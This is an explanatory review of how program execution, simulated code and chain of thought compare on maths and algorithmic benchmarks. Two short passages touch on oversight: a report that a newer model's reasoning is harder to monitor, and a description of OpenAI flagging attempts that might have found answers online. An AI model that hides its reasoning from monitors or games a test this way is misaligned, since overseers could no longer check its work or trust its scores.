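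To benefit from programs, a model also has to be good at writing code. Gao and colleagues tested three OpenAI models trained mainly on ordinary language. The weakest, text-davinci-001, solved 26.5% of GSM8K with chain of thought and 8.6% with programs. Programs did better with text-davinci-002, which scored 46.9% with chain of thought and 65.8% with programs. The strongest, text-davinci-003, scored 65.3% with chain of thought and 69.8% with programs. The lead was smaller because this model was much better at working in words.

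### The same model with and without Python

Grade-school problems soon became too easy for the strongest models. An OpenAI researcher quoted by Willison (2025) recalled that laboratories still reported GSM8K scores in 2024, and that models had since saturated MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, and then AIME. AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. In 2025 it had 30 problems over two papers, each with a whole number from 0 to 999 as its answer. For several models, companies have published AIME scores both with a Python interpreter and without one:

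| Model | AIME 2025, no tools (%) | AIME 2025, with Python (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 88.9 | 98.4 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 92.7 | 99.5 |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | 94.6 | 99.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.0 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.0 | 100 |

The no-tools scores for the three OpenAI models come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025). OpenAI (2025) published the Python scores for o3 and o4-mini four months earlier, when it launched those models. The 99.6 for GPT-5 is second-hand and comes from Wizwand's *Mathematics on AIME Art of Problem Solving 2025 2026 (Score)*, a page that collects results. The last two pairs come from Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025).

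Python raised every model's score by 5 to 13 points, or about one and a half to four problems on a 30-problem exam. It removed most of the errors the models made without tools. Without tools, o3 missed an average of about three problems per attempt at the full set, and with Python it missed about half a problem. The size of the gain is a poor measure of how well a model uses Python, because no score can exceed 100. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 13 points, while Gemini 3 Pro gained 5, which was all it had left to gain.

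OpenAI warned against comparing these results with those of models that had no tools, since a computer makes AIME meaningfully easier, and repeated the warning in *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025). xAI published Grok 4 scores with a Python setting on AIME and on HMMT, another contest for high-school students. The research group Epoch AI argued in *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* that xAI should have left that setting out, because contestants take both exams by hand.

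These objections concern the ranking of one model against another. Comparing a model with itself is still legitimate, but the objections affect what the gain means. If a problem asks how many whole numbers below 1,000 have some unusual property, a contestant needs an idea that makes the count manageable, whereas a program can test every number in a loop. Python then replaces part of the planning as well as the arithmetic, much as library functions did in Līla. Epoch AI also observed that Grok 4, like other language models, favors low-level calculation and shows little of what people would call creativity, so a tool for brute-force calculation suits such models well.

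### What "no tools" and "tools" include

OpenAI ran its reasoning models at high reasoning effort, so each could produce a long hidden chain of thought before it answered, even without tools. None of the no-tools scores is an answer-only score. OpenAI's table also includes GPT-4.1, which came out the same month as o4-mini and does no hidden reasoning. Without tools, GPT-4.1 scored 46.4% on AIME 2025 and 28.9% on HMMT 2025, while o4-mini scored 92.7% and 85.0%. Long reasoning is the most obvious difference between the two models, but not the only one.

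In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model reached a gold-medal score on the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Willison found it most notable that the model had used no tools. But an OpenAI researcher said that the model thinks for hours. The no-tools column in the table above therefore corresponds to the chain-of-thought column in PAL's results, and the table has no equivalent of PAL's direct column. A ban on tools also doesn't stop a model from writing code in its hidden reasoning and working out what the code would print.

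The share of the work that appears in written reasoning may also be changing. OpenAI's 2026 launch page for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because it can solve problems with fewer written steps. A no-tools score for such a model would combine written and unwritten work in unknown proportions.

The with-Python column does not match PAL either, because OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o3 and o4-mini to decide when and how to use tools. Their code-integrated reasoning is close to the piece-by-piece execution that Gao and colleagues mentioned but did not test. A published pair of scores therefore measures how much running code helps a model that already reasons at length, not how well the same model would do if it had to write one program and stop.

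"Tools" can also mean more than Python. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very difficult problems, and its hardest part, Tier 4, consists of 50 research-level problems that can take experts weeks. OpenAI's table for GPT-5 lists FrontierMath scores "with python tool only" of 26.3% for GPT-5, 15.8% for o3 and 15.4% for o4-mini. But Epoch AI gave models web search as well as code execution when it tested three other systems by hand on Tier 4, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* justifies the web search on the grounds that the problems are not public and that looking up mathematical papers is allowed.

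Search can also help a model solve a problem, though. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before GPT-5.4 Pro. In Epoch AI's preliminary analysis, the model appeared to have found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. In such a case, a higher score "with tools" comes from reading, and if a laboratory reports a single figure for search and code together, readers cannot separate their effects.

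A model with search can also sometimes find the exact answers to public problems online, as OpenAI acknowledged when it launched o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI blocked some sites, had another model check each attempt for suspicious behavior, and counted any flagged attempt as wrong.

FrontierMath blurs the formats in another way, because Epoch AI requires each model to submit a Python function that returns the answer. A model that solves a problem entirely in words must still submit a program, even if the program only returns one number.

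Companies' comparison tables can also mix test conditions. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* takes most scores for rival models from their developers' reported figures, so two rows of such a table may come from tests with different prompts, numbers of attempts or levels of reasoning effort. A pair of scores from one developer for one model is safer evidence than a comparison across rows, though even the o3 and o4-mini pairs combine scores published four months apart.

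### Scores near 100

AIME 2025 was too easy to show a large difference in ability between models. Without tools, Gemini 3 Pro scored 95.0% and GPT-5.1 scored 94.0%. On MathArena Apex, a set of very hard contest problems, Gemini 3 Pro scored 23.4% and GPT-5.1 scored 1.0%, according to the same Google table as transcribed in *Gemini 3 model card leaked* (Kellogg, 2025). Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.6% on Apex, although it had matched Gemini 3 Pro's perfect AIME score when both had Python.

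The same thing happened with OpenAI's two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the much smaller gpt-oss-20b. In results published by OpenAI, the smaller model scored slightly higher on AIME 2025 with tools, 98.7% to 97.9%. Both models can solve nearly every problem on that exam with Python, and the gap between their scores is less than one problem. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, the larger model led 80.1% to 71.5% without tools.

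Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion about contest problems. It sorted MathArena's problems by difficulty and found that several models scored above 95% at each of the easier ratings, 2 to 5. At a rating of 6, GPT-5 had the best score, 69%, though only four AIME problems were that hard. GPT-5 solved each of them on at least a quarter of its attempts, so Epoch AI attributed its lost points to unreliability rather than a lack of ability. If so, Python may raise such scores mainly by letting a model check its work.

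The pairs in the table all belong to models released in 2025 and do not carry over to the models of late 2026. The academic results on OpenAI's page for GPT-6 Astra no longer include AIME. On a revised version of FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 87.8%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0%. GPT-5 Pro had solved six of the 48 problems that Epoch AI used in the original version. OpenAI gives only each model's best score at any reasoning effort, with no separate score without Python, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 97.6% depends on running code. With so few problems left unsolved, allowing more tools could hardly raise the score.

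## Separating the writing of a program from the running of it

When a model switches from chain of thought to an executed program, it writes its reasoning in Python instead of English, and an interpreter does the arithmetic instead of the model. Python's strict grammar might lead the model to plan more carefully, or the whole gain might come from the interpreter's error-free arithmetic. PAL's test without an interpreter could not distinguish these explanations, because Codex had to state the program's output immediately, without writing out intermediate steps.

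A fair test needs a condition that changes the notation but still has the model do the calculating. *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) includes such a condition and compares three ways of reaching an answer.

### One program, run two ways

In the language route, the prompt forbids code, and the model reasons in words before it answers. In the simulation route, the model writes a Python program, works through in words what it would do, and then answers, all in a single response. In the execution route, a Python interpreter runs that same program. On the ticket problem, a simulating model would write `a=20*6`, `b=12*8` and `c=a+b`, then note that a is 120, b is 96 and c is 216. The interpreter would run the same lines.

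The model does the calculating both when it reasons in language and when it simulates a program, though the notation differs. Simulation and execution use the same program and differ only in whether the model or an interpreter runs it.

Tong and colleagues used 40 algorithmic tasks from two existing benchmarks and a suite of their own. The tasks include arithmetic on long numbers, sorting, string matching and finding the shortest route through a network. They posed 1,113 problem instances to six models, with three random seeds each, which gave 20,034 sets of three answers. The models were Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash, Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B and Codestral (a model for code), OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

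The language route solved 17.21% of the problems, simulation 17.37% and execution 48.84%. The researchers resampled the problems many times to estimate 95% intervals for the gaps. The gap between simulation and language was 0.15 points (−0.30 to 0.61), and the gap between execution and simulation was 31.47 points (29.20 to 33.71).

The interval contains zero and is narrow, so code notation is unlikely to improve the average by more than about 0.6 points, though this doesn't prove that the two routes are equal. The individual models varied a little more. GPT-4o mini did 1.2 points worse when it simulated code, and Codestral did 0.8 points better. Real execution added 23 to 37 points for every model.

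### When simulation and execution disagree

Because both routes use the same program, each pair of answers falls into one of four groups. Tong and colleagues report the two groups in which the routes disagree, and the other two follow by subtraction:

| | Interpreter right | Interpreter wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation right | 15.76% | 1.61% |
| Simulation wrong | 33.08% | 49.55% |

When an interpreter ran the models' programs, the answer was correct in 48.84% of cases. In 33.08% of cases, the program was correct but the models got a wrong answer when they worked through it themselves, so they failed to carry out about two thirds of their own correct programs.

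The 1.61% measures a possible advantage of simulation. A model that reads through its own code could notice a mistake, or get past a line that would crash, and still reach the right answer. Tong and colleagues treat the figure as an upper limit on such repairs because a model may have ignored the program and solved the problem directly. Simulation would be more accurate than execution only if repairs outnumbered simulation errors, but here the errors were about 20 times as common.

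Both routes failed in almost half of all cases. Of the failures that Tong and colleagues classified, 70% were programs that ran but returned a wrong answer. Another 12% crashed, 9% were not valid Python and 9% timed out. The mix depended on the model. Almost a third of Claude Haiku 4.5's failures were time-outs, so some of its programs may have been correct but too slow.

### What the interpreter contributed

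The scores by type of task suggest that "execution" covers more than arithmetic. The largest gain came from six tasks that the paper classes as NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves them both quickly and exactly in every case, such as finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. On these tasks, the scores were 17.6% for language, 16.8% for simulation and 69.7% for execution. These tasks make up about a third of the problem instances but account for more than half of the overall gain from execution.

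The interpreter had access to several libraries, including PuLP, which passes optimization problems to a ready-made solver. A model using PuLP only has to describe the quantities and constraints, but to simulate the same program it would have to do the solver's search itself, in words. So some of the 31-point gap may come from methods the model never wrote, much as library functions inflated the gains from programs in Līla. Three basic arithmetic tasks measure calculation alone more cleanly, with accuracy of 46.2% for language, 47.3% for simulation and 86.2% for execution.

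On the arithmetic tasks, language and simulation scored about a point apart at around 46%, which left plenty of room for a difference to show. This answers the objection that their tie at averages near 17% arose only because both routes were too weak.

On ten other tasks, including some in sorting and scheduling, all three routes scored zero. The reference answers were probably in a form that the models' answers didn't match. Sorting a list takes one Python command, and it is hard to believe that none of the six models could write a program to do it. These tasks contain only 106 of the 1,113 problems, and they lower all three scores alike.

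### The theory

Tong and colleagues also argue mathematically that code should be no worse than words as a medium for reasoning. They divide the trace, which is whatever the model writes between the problem and the answer, into a core that contains everything that determines the answer and a surface that contains the rest. In the ticket problem, the core is the sum 6 × 20 + 8 × 12, while the surface includes the choice of a, b and c as variable names, or a phrase such as "the students pay".

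The argument then makes three assumptions:

- Code and words contain the same core.
- The surface of a trace in words is the surface of the code plus some extra variation, because English offers more ways to say the same thing than Python does.
- The extra variation averages out to zero, whatever the core and the code's surface are. Extra wording is pure noise, with no information about the answer.

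Next comes a reader that turns a trace into a numerical answer by a weighted sum of its features. If the reader gives some weight v to the surface, noise there leaks into its answers. In the simplest case, with one surface feature, the expected squared errors (the "risk") of the same reader on the two kinds of trace differ by

risk on words − risk on code = v² × (variance of the extra wording).

A square and a variance can't be negative, so the reader never does worse on code than on words. If the extra wording has a variance of 2 and the reader gives the surface a weight v of 0.5, its expected squared error is 0.5 higher on words than on code. If the reader ignores the surface, v is zero and the error is the same on both. The paper's theorem extends this result to every linear reader with any number of features.

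The algebra is sound, but the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions. People who think that reasoning in words helps usually think so because the words contain something the program lacks, and the third assumption rules that out. The first assumption rules out a program that misstates the problem. The theorem also covers only reading a trace, while a model has to write one too. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions may fail if code omits relevant information or if language carries a useful signal, and they present the theory mainly as a source of intuition.

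One experiment tested the idea by having models translate their own programs into English. Each model then answered the problem with no reasoning trace, with its original reasoning in words, or with the translated program. Across three models, with 1,000 problems each, accuracy did not differ significantly between the original reasoning and the translated program, and both beat having no trace.

A follow-up with Claude Haiku 4.5 is less favorable. The model solved 32.7% of the problems with no trace, 55.7% with its original reasoning, and between 42.4% and 50.0% with translated programs, depending on how many examples the translation prompt contained. One likely reason is that reasoning in words already includes the intermediate results, whereas a translated program only describes calculations that the model still has to do. If so, the useful information in the words was the calculated results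 rather than a better plan.

### The same question on word problems

Two years earlier, Sprague and colleagues had run a similar experiment on GSM8K and on GSM-Hard, its version with large numbers. They had models write a Python program as a plan and then varied how the answer came out of it. The model either stated the answer immediately, worked through the program step by step, or left it to an interpreter. They also tested direct answers and ordinary chain of thought. These are the percentages solved by two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters:

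| Model writes | Answer comes from | GSM8K, 8B | GSM8K, 70B | GSM-Hard, 8B | GSM-Hard, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Model, at once | 20.1 | 39.1 | 4.4 | 12.8 |
| Program | Model, at once | 19.6 | 42.2 | 5.5 | 15.8 |
| Program | Model, step by step | 78.7 | 94.7 | 32.4 | 49.7 |
| Program | Interpreter | 80.3 | 94.4 | 57.9 | 68.0 |
| Steps in words | Model | 86.4 | 96.1 | 32.4 | 47.8 |

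Writing a program first helped very little if the model then had to answer immediately. On GSM8K, it raised the larger model's score by 3 points and did not improve the smaller model's. To score well, both models needed to work through the program in writing or have Python run it.

How much the interpreter helped depended on the size of the numbers in the problems. On GSM-Hard it beat chain of thought by 20 to 26 points for these two models. On GSM8K it did slightly worse than chain of thought for both, and for GPT-4o mini (90.5% against 94.2%). Only Mistral 7B, the weakest of the four models tested, did better on GSM8K with Python (59.8% against 56.2%). Sprague and colleagues describe chain of thought as a "poor (but universal) approximation" to a tool that executes the plan. That fits the GSM-Hard results, but on GSM8K, where the numbers are small, chain of thought did about as well as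 the interpreter.

Their control is looser than the one Tong and colleagues used, because the prompts for the interpreter condition came from PAL and the prompts for the other program conditions came from a different paper. The interpreter therefore did not necessarily run the same programs that the models worked through on their own.

Sprague and colleagues also tested logic problems, for which the model translated the text into formal statements and a theorem prover drew the conclusion. On the easier deductive problems in a set called ContextHub, the prover raised the larger Llama's score from 67.5% with chain of thought to 91.7%. On another set, FOLIO, the same model scored 70.0% with the prover and 72.4% with chain of thought. The prover can help only when the model translates the problem into statements it can run, and it could not run 17% of that model's FOLIO translations or 47% of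 Mistral 7B's.

### Simulating only what Python cannot run

A third experiment, *Chain of Code* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024), uses simulation to supplement the interpreter on problems that require both calculation and judgment. One example lists an orange, a violin, some peaches and other objects, and asks how many are fruits. Python can do the counting, but it has no function for deciding whether a violin is a fruit.

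In Chain of Code, the model writes a program that can call functions it hasn't defined, such as `is_fruit`. Python runs the program one line at a time. When a line fails, the model supplies the result that the line should have produced, here "True" or "False", and Python continues. Li and colleagues call the model in this role an "LMulator".

They tested Chain of Code with OpenAI's text-davinci-003 on BIG-Bench Hard, 23 tasks that had been difficult for language models. Chain of Code scored 84%, chain of thought 72% and direct answers 55%. When only Python ran the programs, and any program with a line it could not run counted as a failure, the score fell to 48%. The loss was mostly in the language tasks, where Python alone scored 18% and Chain of Code scored 74%, the same as chain of thought.

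Li and colleagues also removed the interpreter and had the model simulate every line. The model scored 63% when it wrote down the program's state, meaning the value of each variable, as it went along, and 57% when it gave only the final answer.

GSM8K was simpler because Python could run nearly every program from start to finish. Chain of Code and Python alone both scored 71%, and chain of thought scored 63%. Simulation scored 45% with the state written down and 22% without it, while direct answers scored 16%.

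### Agreement and disagreement

Models do barely better when they write a program and then immediately state its output than when they answer directly. Li and colleagues found a 6-point difference on GSM8K, and Sprague and colleagues found an average difference of about 2 points across four models. These findings are in line with PAL's earlier result.

The experiments also agree that an interpreter beats step-by-step simulation on average, although the advantage was small on GSM8K in the later study. They disagree about whether simulated code is as good as reasoning in words. The table gives the differences in percentage points, with the results of Sprague and colleagues averaged over their four models:

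| Experiment | Problems | Simulated code minus steps in words | Executed code minus simulated code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues | 40 algorithmic tasks | 0 | +31 |
| Sprague and colleagues | GSM8K | −6 | +4 |
| Sprague and colleagues | GSM-Hard | 0 | +22 |
| Li and colleagues | GSM8K | −18 | +26 |
| Li and colleagues | Algorithmic part of BIG-Bench Hard | −13 | +22 |

Li and colleagues used text-davinci-003, which was older and weaker than most of the other models, and that may explain part of the difference. What the model wrote during the simulation probably matters too. Li and colleagues had it record the state once per line of code. In their version of the tennis ball problem, one line adds 2 × 3 to the starting 5, so the recorded state goes from 5 to 11 without the intermediate 6 that a chain of thought includes. Tong and colleagues let the model reason about its program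 in words, so it could write down any number of intermediate results.

Li and colleagues' most extreme result fits this explanation. One task consists of long expressions such as ((−3 + 5 × 8 × −4) − (9 − 8 × −7)), which can fit on one line of a program. Chain of thought solved 48% of these problems and Python solved all of them. Simulation solved 0% with the state written down and 1% without, presumably because the model had to produce the value of the whole line at once.

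In a few tasks, though, simulated code was much better than words. On questions about when an event could have taken place, chain of thought scored 60%, while simulation scored 93% with the state and 99% without. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models as Compilers*, likewise reported that models did better on algorithmic tasks when they simulated the execution of pseudocode than with either chain of thought or executed programs. The tie that Tong and colleagues found is an average over 40 tasks, so notation can still matter for particular tasks and prompts.

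### Does the result carry over to word problems?

The tasks used by Tong and colleagues state exactly what to compute, so they leave almost nothing to formalise. With a word problem, a model must first turn the text into a calculation, and code could conceivably help or hinder that step. PAL's scores dropped when its programs used single-letter variable names, which suggests that some features of notation affect this step. An experiment on fully specified tasks would not detect such an effect.

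The evidence from word problems still suggests that written steps help mainly with execution. Cheng and colleagues measured how much chain of thought improved each part of the job for four models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. On average, it raised accuracy by 62.8 points on ordinary word problems and 58.7 points on the bare arithmetic, but by only 17.6 points when the model had to give the numerical expression and 6.7 points when it had to give the symbolic one. The models also made many formalisation errors, which an interpreter would not fix. On the symbolic questions, Llama 3 8B got 45.7% right and the largest model, Qwen2.5 32B, got 76.8%.

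Execution added 31 points on the algorithmic tasks, but on GSM8K, Sprague and colleagues found that chain of thought was as good as Python for all but the weakest model. The gain was larger on the algorithmic tasks because they involve long numbers and laborious searches, which most grade-school problems don't.

Stronger models also gain less from the interpreter. Tong and colleagues ran a smaller test on 350 problems with two frontier models of early 2026. GPT-5.4 solved 42.6% in words, 41.4% by simulation and 54.0% by execution, a gain of about 13 points for execution over simulation. The execution score leaves out 26 problems with no usable result. Counting those as failures lowers the score to 50.0% and the gain to under 9 points.

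Too many results are missing from the Claude Opus 4.6 scores to conclude whether code notation helps or hurts. The model scored 52.7% in words on 330 problems, 73.4% by simulation on 158, and 77.5% by execution on 138. If the missing results are counted as wrong, the scores out of all 350 problems are 49.7%, 33.1% and 30.6%, which reverses the order.

### How well current models simulate programs

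Models have become much better at running code in their reasoning tokens. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, most of them solutions to programming contests. Models had to predict, without tools, what each program prints. Each program came with one input that gives a short run and another that gives a longer one.

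Language models predict a program's output much more accurately when they have space to work through it in writing. At high reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol predicted 93.0% of the outputs correctly on short runs and 77.0% on long ones. With reasoning set to the minimum, it scored 46.2% and 32.9%. Qwen3.8 27B, a smaller model, gained even more from written reasoning, rising from 12.2% to 82.0% on short runs. Sprague and colleagues found the same pattern with far weaker models.

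Models still did worse on long runs. One program that loops through a string of zeros and ones takes 5 steps on the short input and 1,002 on the long one. When models had to report the values of a program's variables partway through a long run, GPT-5.6 Sol's score dropped to 65.5%. On one complicated library routine, it answered 6 of 120 questions correctly, and no other model setting answered any correctly. The longer inputs also changed the numbers involved and the path through the code, so length alone may not explain the drop.

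A program for a typical word problem has a few lines and no long loops, so a current reasoning model can probably simulate it almost perfectly. Whether the model uses an interpreter or written reasoning may now make little difference to its score on such problems.

The remaining gap is partly due to training. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) trained models on step-by-step, plain-language explanations of real program runs, then used reinforcement learning to reward exact predictions of a program's output. Training on the explanations raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 48.5% to 75.5% on a test of short Python functions. Meta's Code World Model, which had already trained on records of program runs, improved from 57.7% to 80.2% at predicting the output of its own solutions to contest problems. Maimon and colleagues still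 list arithmetic with large numbers as a weakness, and GSM-Hard showed the clearest advantage for an interpreter on such arithmetic.

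## Results by subject: algebra, number theory, counting and geometry

A Python interpreter helps most when it can do much of the work, and how much it can do varies by subject. Researchers who split their results by subject have mostly found large gains from programs in algebra, number theory and counting. Their findings on geometry conflict, as did the results on Līla's two geometry datasets.

### Program of Thoughts

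An early breakdown by subject comes from *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022), which appeared shortly after PAL. It also had Codex write Python for an interpreter to run, but its programs could do more than arithmetic. In one example, the unknown is an interest rate that satisfies a cubic equation. Codex got the rate wrong with chain of thought, but its program solved the equation using the algebra library SymPy.

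The model could also continue after the program had run. In a problem about two trains, the program printed 2.05, the number of hours after 11 a.m. when the trains meet. The answer options were clock times, so the model received this result in a second prompt, with an instruction to finish the problem in words (0.05 hours is 3 minutes, so the trains meet at 1:03 p.m.).

Chen and colleagues also tested the method with an instruction and no solved examples. The model then tended to write its reasoning in comments and leave little code for the interpreter to run, so they lowered the probability of the "#" symbol that begins a comment. Codex solved 57.0% of GSM8K this way. They compared this with a chain-of-thought score of 40.5% from GPT-3, so the gap reflects a difference between models as well as formats.

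On ordinary word problems the method did about as well as PAL. It scored 71.6% on GSM8K and 61.8% on GSM-Hard, both within a point of the scores Gao and colleagues reported. It was about 6 points ahead on SVAMP and ASDiv, but the choice of solved examples in the prompt may explain that. When Chen and colleagues used only two examples, changing which two moved the score by up to 7 points.

AQuA is a set of multiple-choice problems that Ling and colleagues collected in 2017. Codex solved 29.5% of its 253 test questions with direct answers, 45.3% with chain of thought and 54.1% with programs. Adding a calculator to the chain of thought did not change the score. Programs also raised GPT-4's score from 72.4% to 84.4%.

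Chen and colleagues sorted the questions by hand into eight types. Programs outperformed chain of thought most on linear and polynomial equations, "iterative" questions (which repeat a calculation many times), symbolic questions and combinatorics (counting arrangements). The two formats did about equally well on arithmetic, probability and geometry.

They conclude that programs help more on harder problems. The results fit at least as well with the explanation that the types with large gains are those where Python supplies a method, such as an equation solver or a loop. The evidence for either explanation is thin because the 253 questions are split into eight types, about 32 each on average, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 17 points.

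### Why the subject matters: two worked problems

How many whole numbers from 1 to 300 are divisible by both 2 and 3? Such numbers are exactly the multiples of 6, so the answer is 300/6 = 50. A model that misses this fact can still write a program that checks every number:

```
count = 0
for n in range(1, 301):
    if n % 2 == 0 and n % 3 == 0:
        count = count + 1
print(count)
```

The expression `n % 2` gives the remainder after dividing n by 2, so the third line tests the two conditions in the question. The interpreter prints 50. The program mostly translates the question into code, and the loop makes the insight about multiples of 6 unnecessary.

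A model working in words could also check all 300 numbers, but it would rarely finish without a mistake. Chen and colleagues point out that a model that gets each addition right 90% of the time has less than a 1% chance of getting 50 in a row right. Even with 99% accuracy per check, a model would get all 300 checks right only about 5% of the time.

In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) compare the number of tokens needed to check a range of numbers in code and in writing. A loop takes a few dozen tokens whether it covers 300 numbers or 10 million, while a written check gets longer as the range grows. Models can only output a limited number of tokens, so some methods that are practical in code are too long to write out.

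The loop can also give the right answer despite a common mistake. A program that uses `range(300)`, which runs from 0 to 299, wrongly counts 0 and misses 300, but the two errors cancel and it still prints 50. For numbers up to 10^30, the loop would not finish in any practical amount of time, while the insight would still require only one division.

The second problem is about a hall 6 meters long and 6 meters wide, whose floor and ceiling together have the same area as its four walls. What is its volume? The floor and ceiling are 36 square meters each, or 72 together. If the height is h, each wall has an area of 6h, so the four walls have an area of 24h. Setting 24h equal to 72 gives a height of 3 meters and a volume of 6 × 6 × 3 = 108 cubic meters. As a program:

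```
side = 6
floor_and_ceiling = 2 * side * side
height = floor_and_ceiling / (4 * side)
print(side * side * height)
```

Here the interpreter does a few small calculations that a model could easily do itself. Nearly all the work is in the set-up, which the model has to get right in any format. If it leaves out the ceiling, the program still runs without an error and prints 54.0. A program that tried every height from 1 meter upwards would need the same set-up, because it would use the same equation to test each height.

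Many questions in number theory and counting state a condition that a computer can test directly. In geometry, the solver often has to derive the condition from a description of a shape before a computer can test it.

### Code-integrated reasoning

*Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (Bai, Min and colleagues, 2025) studies reasoning in which the model reads the results of its code before it continues.

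Bai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, on 38,000 problems using reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behavior more likely. The model received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. They first let the model run code up to twice per problem, then raised the limit to three and later to four. They also excluded the interpreter's output from the training signal so that the model would not learn to imitate text it had not written.

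To keep training stable, they ran code only when the model had completed a properly marked block. The usual approach is to run code once the model writes a particular marker after it, which can miss a program if the marker doesn't appear. By the end of training, the model used code on nearly every problem.

The table gives the percentage of problems solved. The first two score columns are for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, working in text and with code. The last is for the model that Bai and colleagues trained from the base version of the same network.

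| Test | Problems | Text only | With code | After training with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 500 | 75.0 | 78.8 | 86.4 |
| AMC 2023 | 40 | 45.2 | 59.3 | 74.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 8.1 | 25.8 | 42.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 5.0 | 18.8 | 29.2 |
| OlymMATH | 100 | 3.4 | 18.4 | 31.6 |

MATH500 is a sample of MATH, AMC is a contest for middle- and high-school students, and OlymMATH contains olympiad-level problems. Scores on every test except MATH500 are averages over 16 attempts at each problem. On AIME 2024, this gives 480 attempts, of which 39 were correct in text and 124 with code.

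Other researchers improved similar 7-billion-parameter models by reinforcement learning in text alone, and the best of these scored 31.3% on AIME 2024, more than the untrained model with code. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which reasons at length in words, scored 51.3% but used about 13,000 tokens per problem, while the model trained with code averaged about 1,600. At this size, code mainly reduced the number of tokens needed for good performance.

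Bai and colleagues divided the problems in AIME 2024 and OlymMATH into algebra, geometry, combinatorics and number theory. They compared the original model working in text, the original model with code, and the trained model with code. Code brought large gains in algebra, number theory and combinatorics, and training increased them. In geometry, code helped only marginally before training, and the gain after training was still much smaller than in the other subjects.

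Their explanation is that geometry problems require spatial reasoning from the start, so code cannot help if the solver misunderstands the figure. The hall problem is a simple case of this, but their own example of a geometry failure illustrates it poorly.

The problem concerns a tetrahedron, a solid with four triangular faces, whose opposite edges are equal, with lengths √41, √80 and √89 for the three pairs. The task is to find the distance from each face to the interior point equally far from all four. That distance is r = 3V/A, where V is the volume and A is the total area of the faces. The model stated this formula and chose a correct method for the volume, but treated the faces other than ABC as equal in area. Bai and colleagues identify that last step as the mistake.

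The step is correct. Every face of this tetrahedron has sides of √41, √80 and √89, so all four areas are equal. The total area is 24√21, the volume is 160/3, and the distance is 20√21/63, or about 1.455. The model's program printed 2.060, so the error must be in the code or the values it used. The model then had to turn this decimal into an exact expression and wrote 8√5/7, which is about 2.556 and does not match the program's output. The model's plan was sound, and with an exact calculation in SymPy it would not have had to guess the final expression.

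### When the code runs and when it fails

Bai and colleagues also checked whether the trained model's code ran. They looked at 960 responses, 16 for each of the 60 problems in AIME 2024 and 2025. All the code ran in 60.6% of the correct responses and 36.0% of the wrong ones. The other 39.4% of correct responses contained some code that failed. Converted into approximate numbers of responses, the results are:

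| | All code ran | Some code failed |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 209 | 136 |
| Wrong answer | 221 | 394 |

They attribute the 36.0% to code that ran but was logically flawed, and suggest that the model accepts such output too readily. A program that leaves out the ceiling of the hall would fall into this group. But the code may not have been at fault every time, since the model may have made its mistake in the text before or after it.

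They also suggest that failed code can help, because an error message prompts the model to revise its work. Overall, though, responses in which all the code ran were right 49% of the time, compared with 26% for those with a failure. Harder problems may cause both failed code and wrong answers, so this doesn't show that the failures caused the wrong answers.

The evidence for successful repairs is also limited. Some code failed but the last piece ran in only about 5% of the correct responses (17 in all). In another 34.5%, the last piece of code failed, so the model must have found the answer some other way, such as by reasoning in words or from an earlier result.

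### A study that found large gains in geometry

Bagheri Nezhad, Li and Agrawal (2025) reached a different result in *SymCode*. They prompted three models to write a complete SymPy program for each problem, including checks on the answer, and compared this with several ways of reasoning in words. On the olympiad problems in OlympiadBench, programs helped most in combinatorics and geometry, moderately in number theory and least in algebra, because the models already did well in algebra without code.

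One of the geometry problems suggests why programs did so well. Triangle ABC has sides AB = 4, BC = 6 and AC = 8. Squares ABQR and BCST lie outside the triangle, and the task is to find the length QT. A program can put B at the origin, work out coordinates for the other points and calculate the distance exactly. The SymPy program gave the correct answer, 2√10. Of the two approaches in words, one gave 12 and the other gave a complicated expression with nested square roots.

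Much of the benefit of SymPy programs comes from exact algebra. On AIME problems, GPT-5 nano solved 61.7% with them and 58.5% when the checks were removed. With ordinary numerical Python instead of SymPy, and still no checks, it solved 48.3%, slightly below the 51.6% for chain of thought.

"Geometry" covers very different kinds of problems. Coordinates work well when a problem gives the lengths and describes the figure completely. Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues report that their method does poorly on synthetic proofs, which reason from the properties of shapes without coordinates, and on counting arguments that are hard to express in SymPy.

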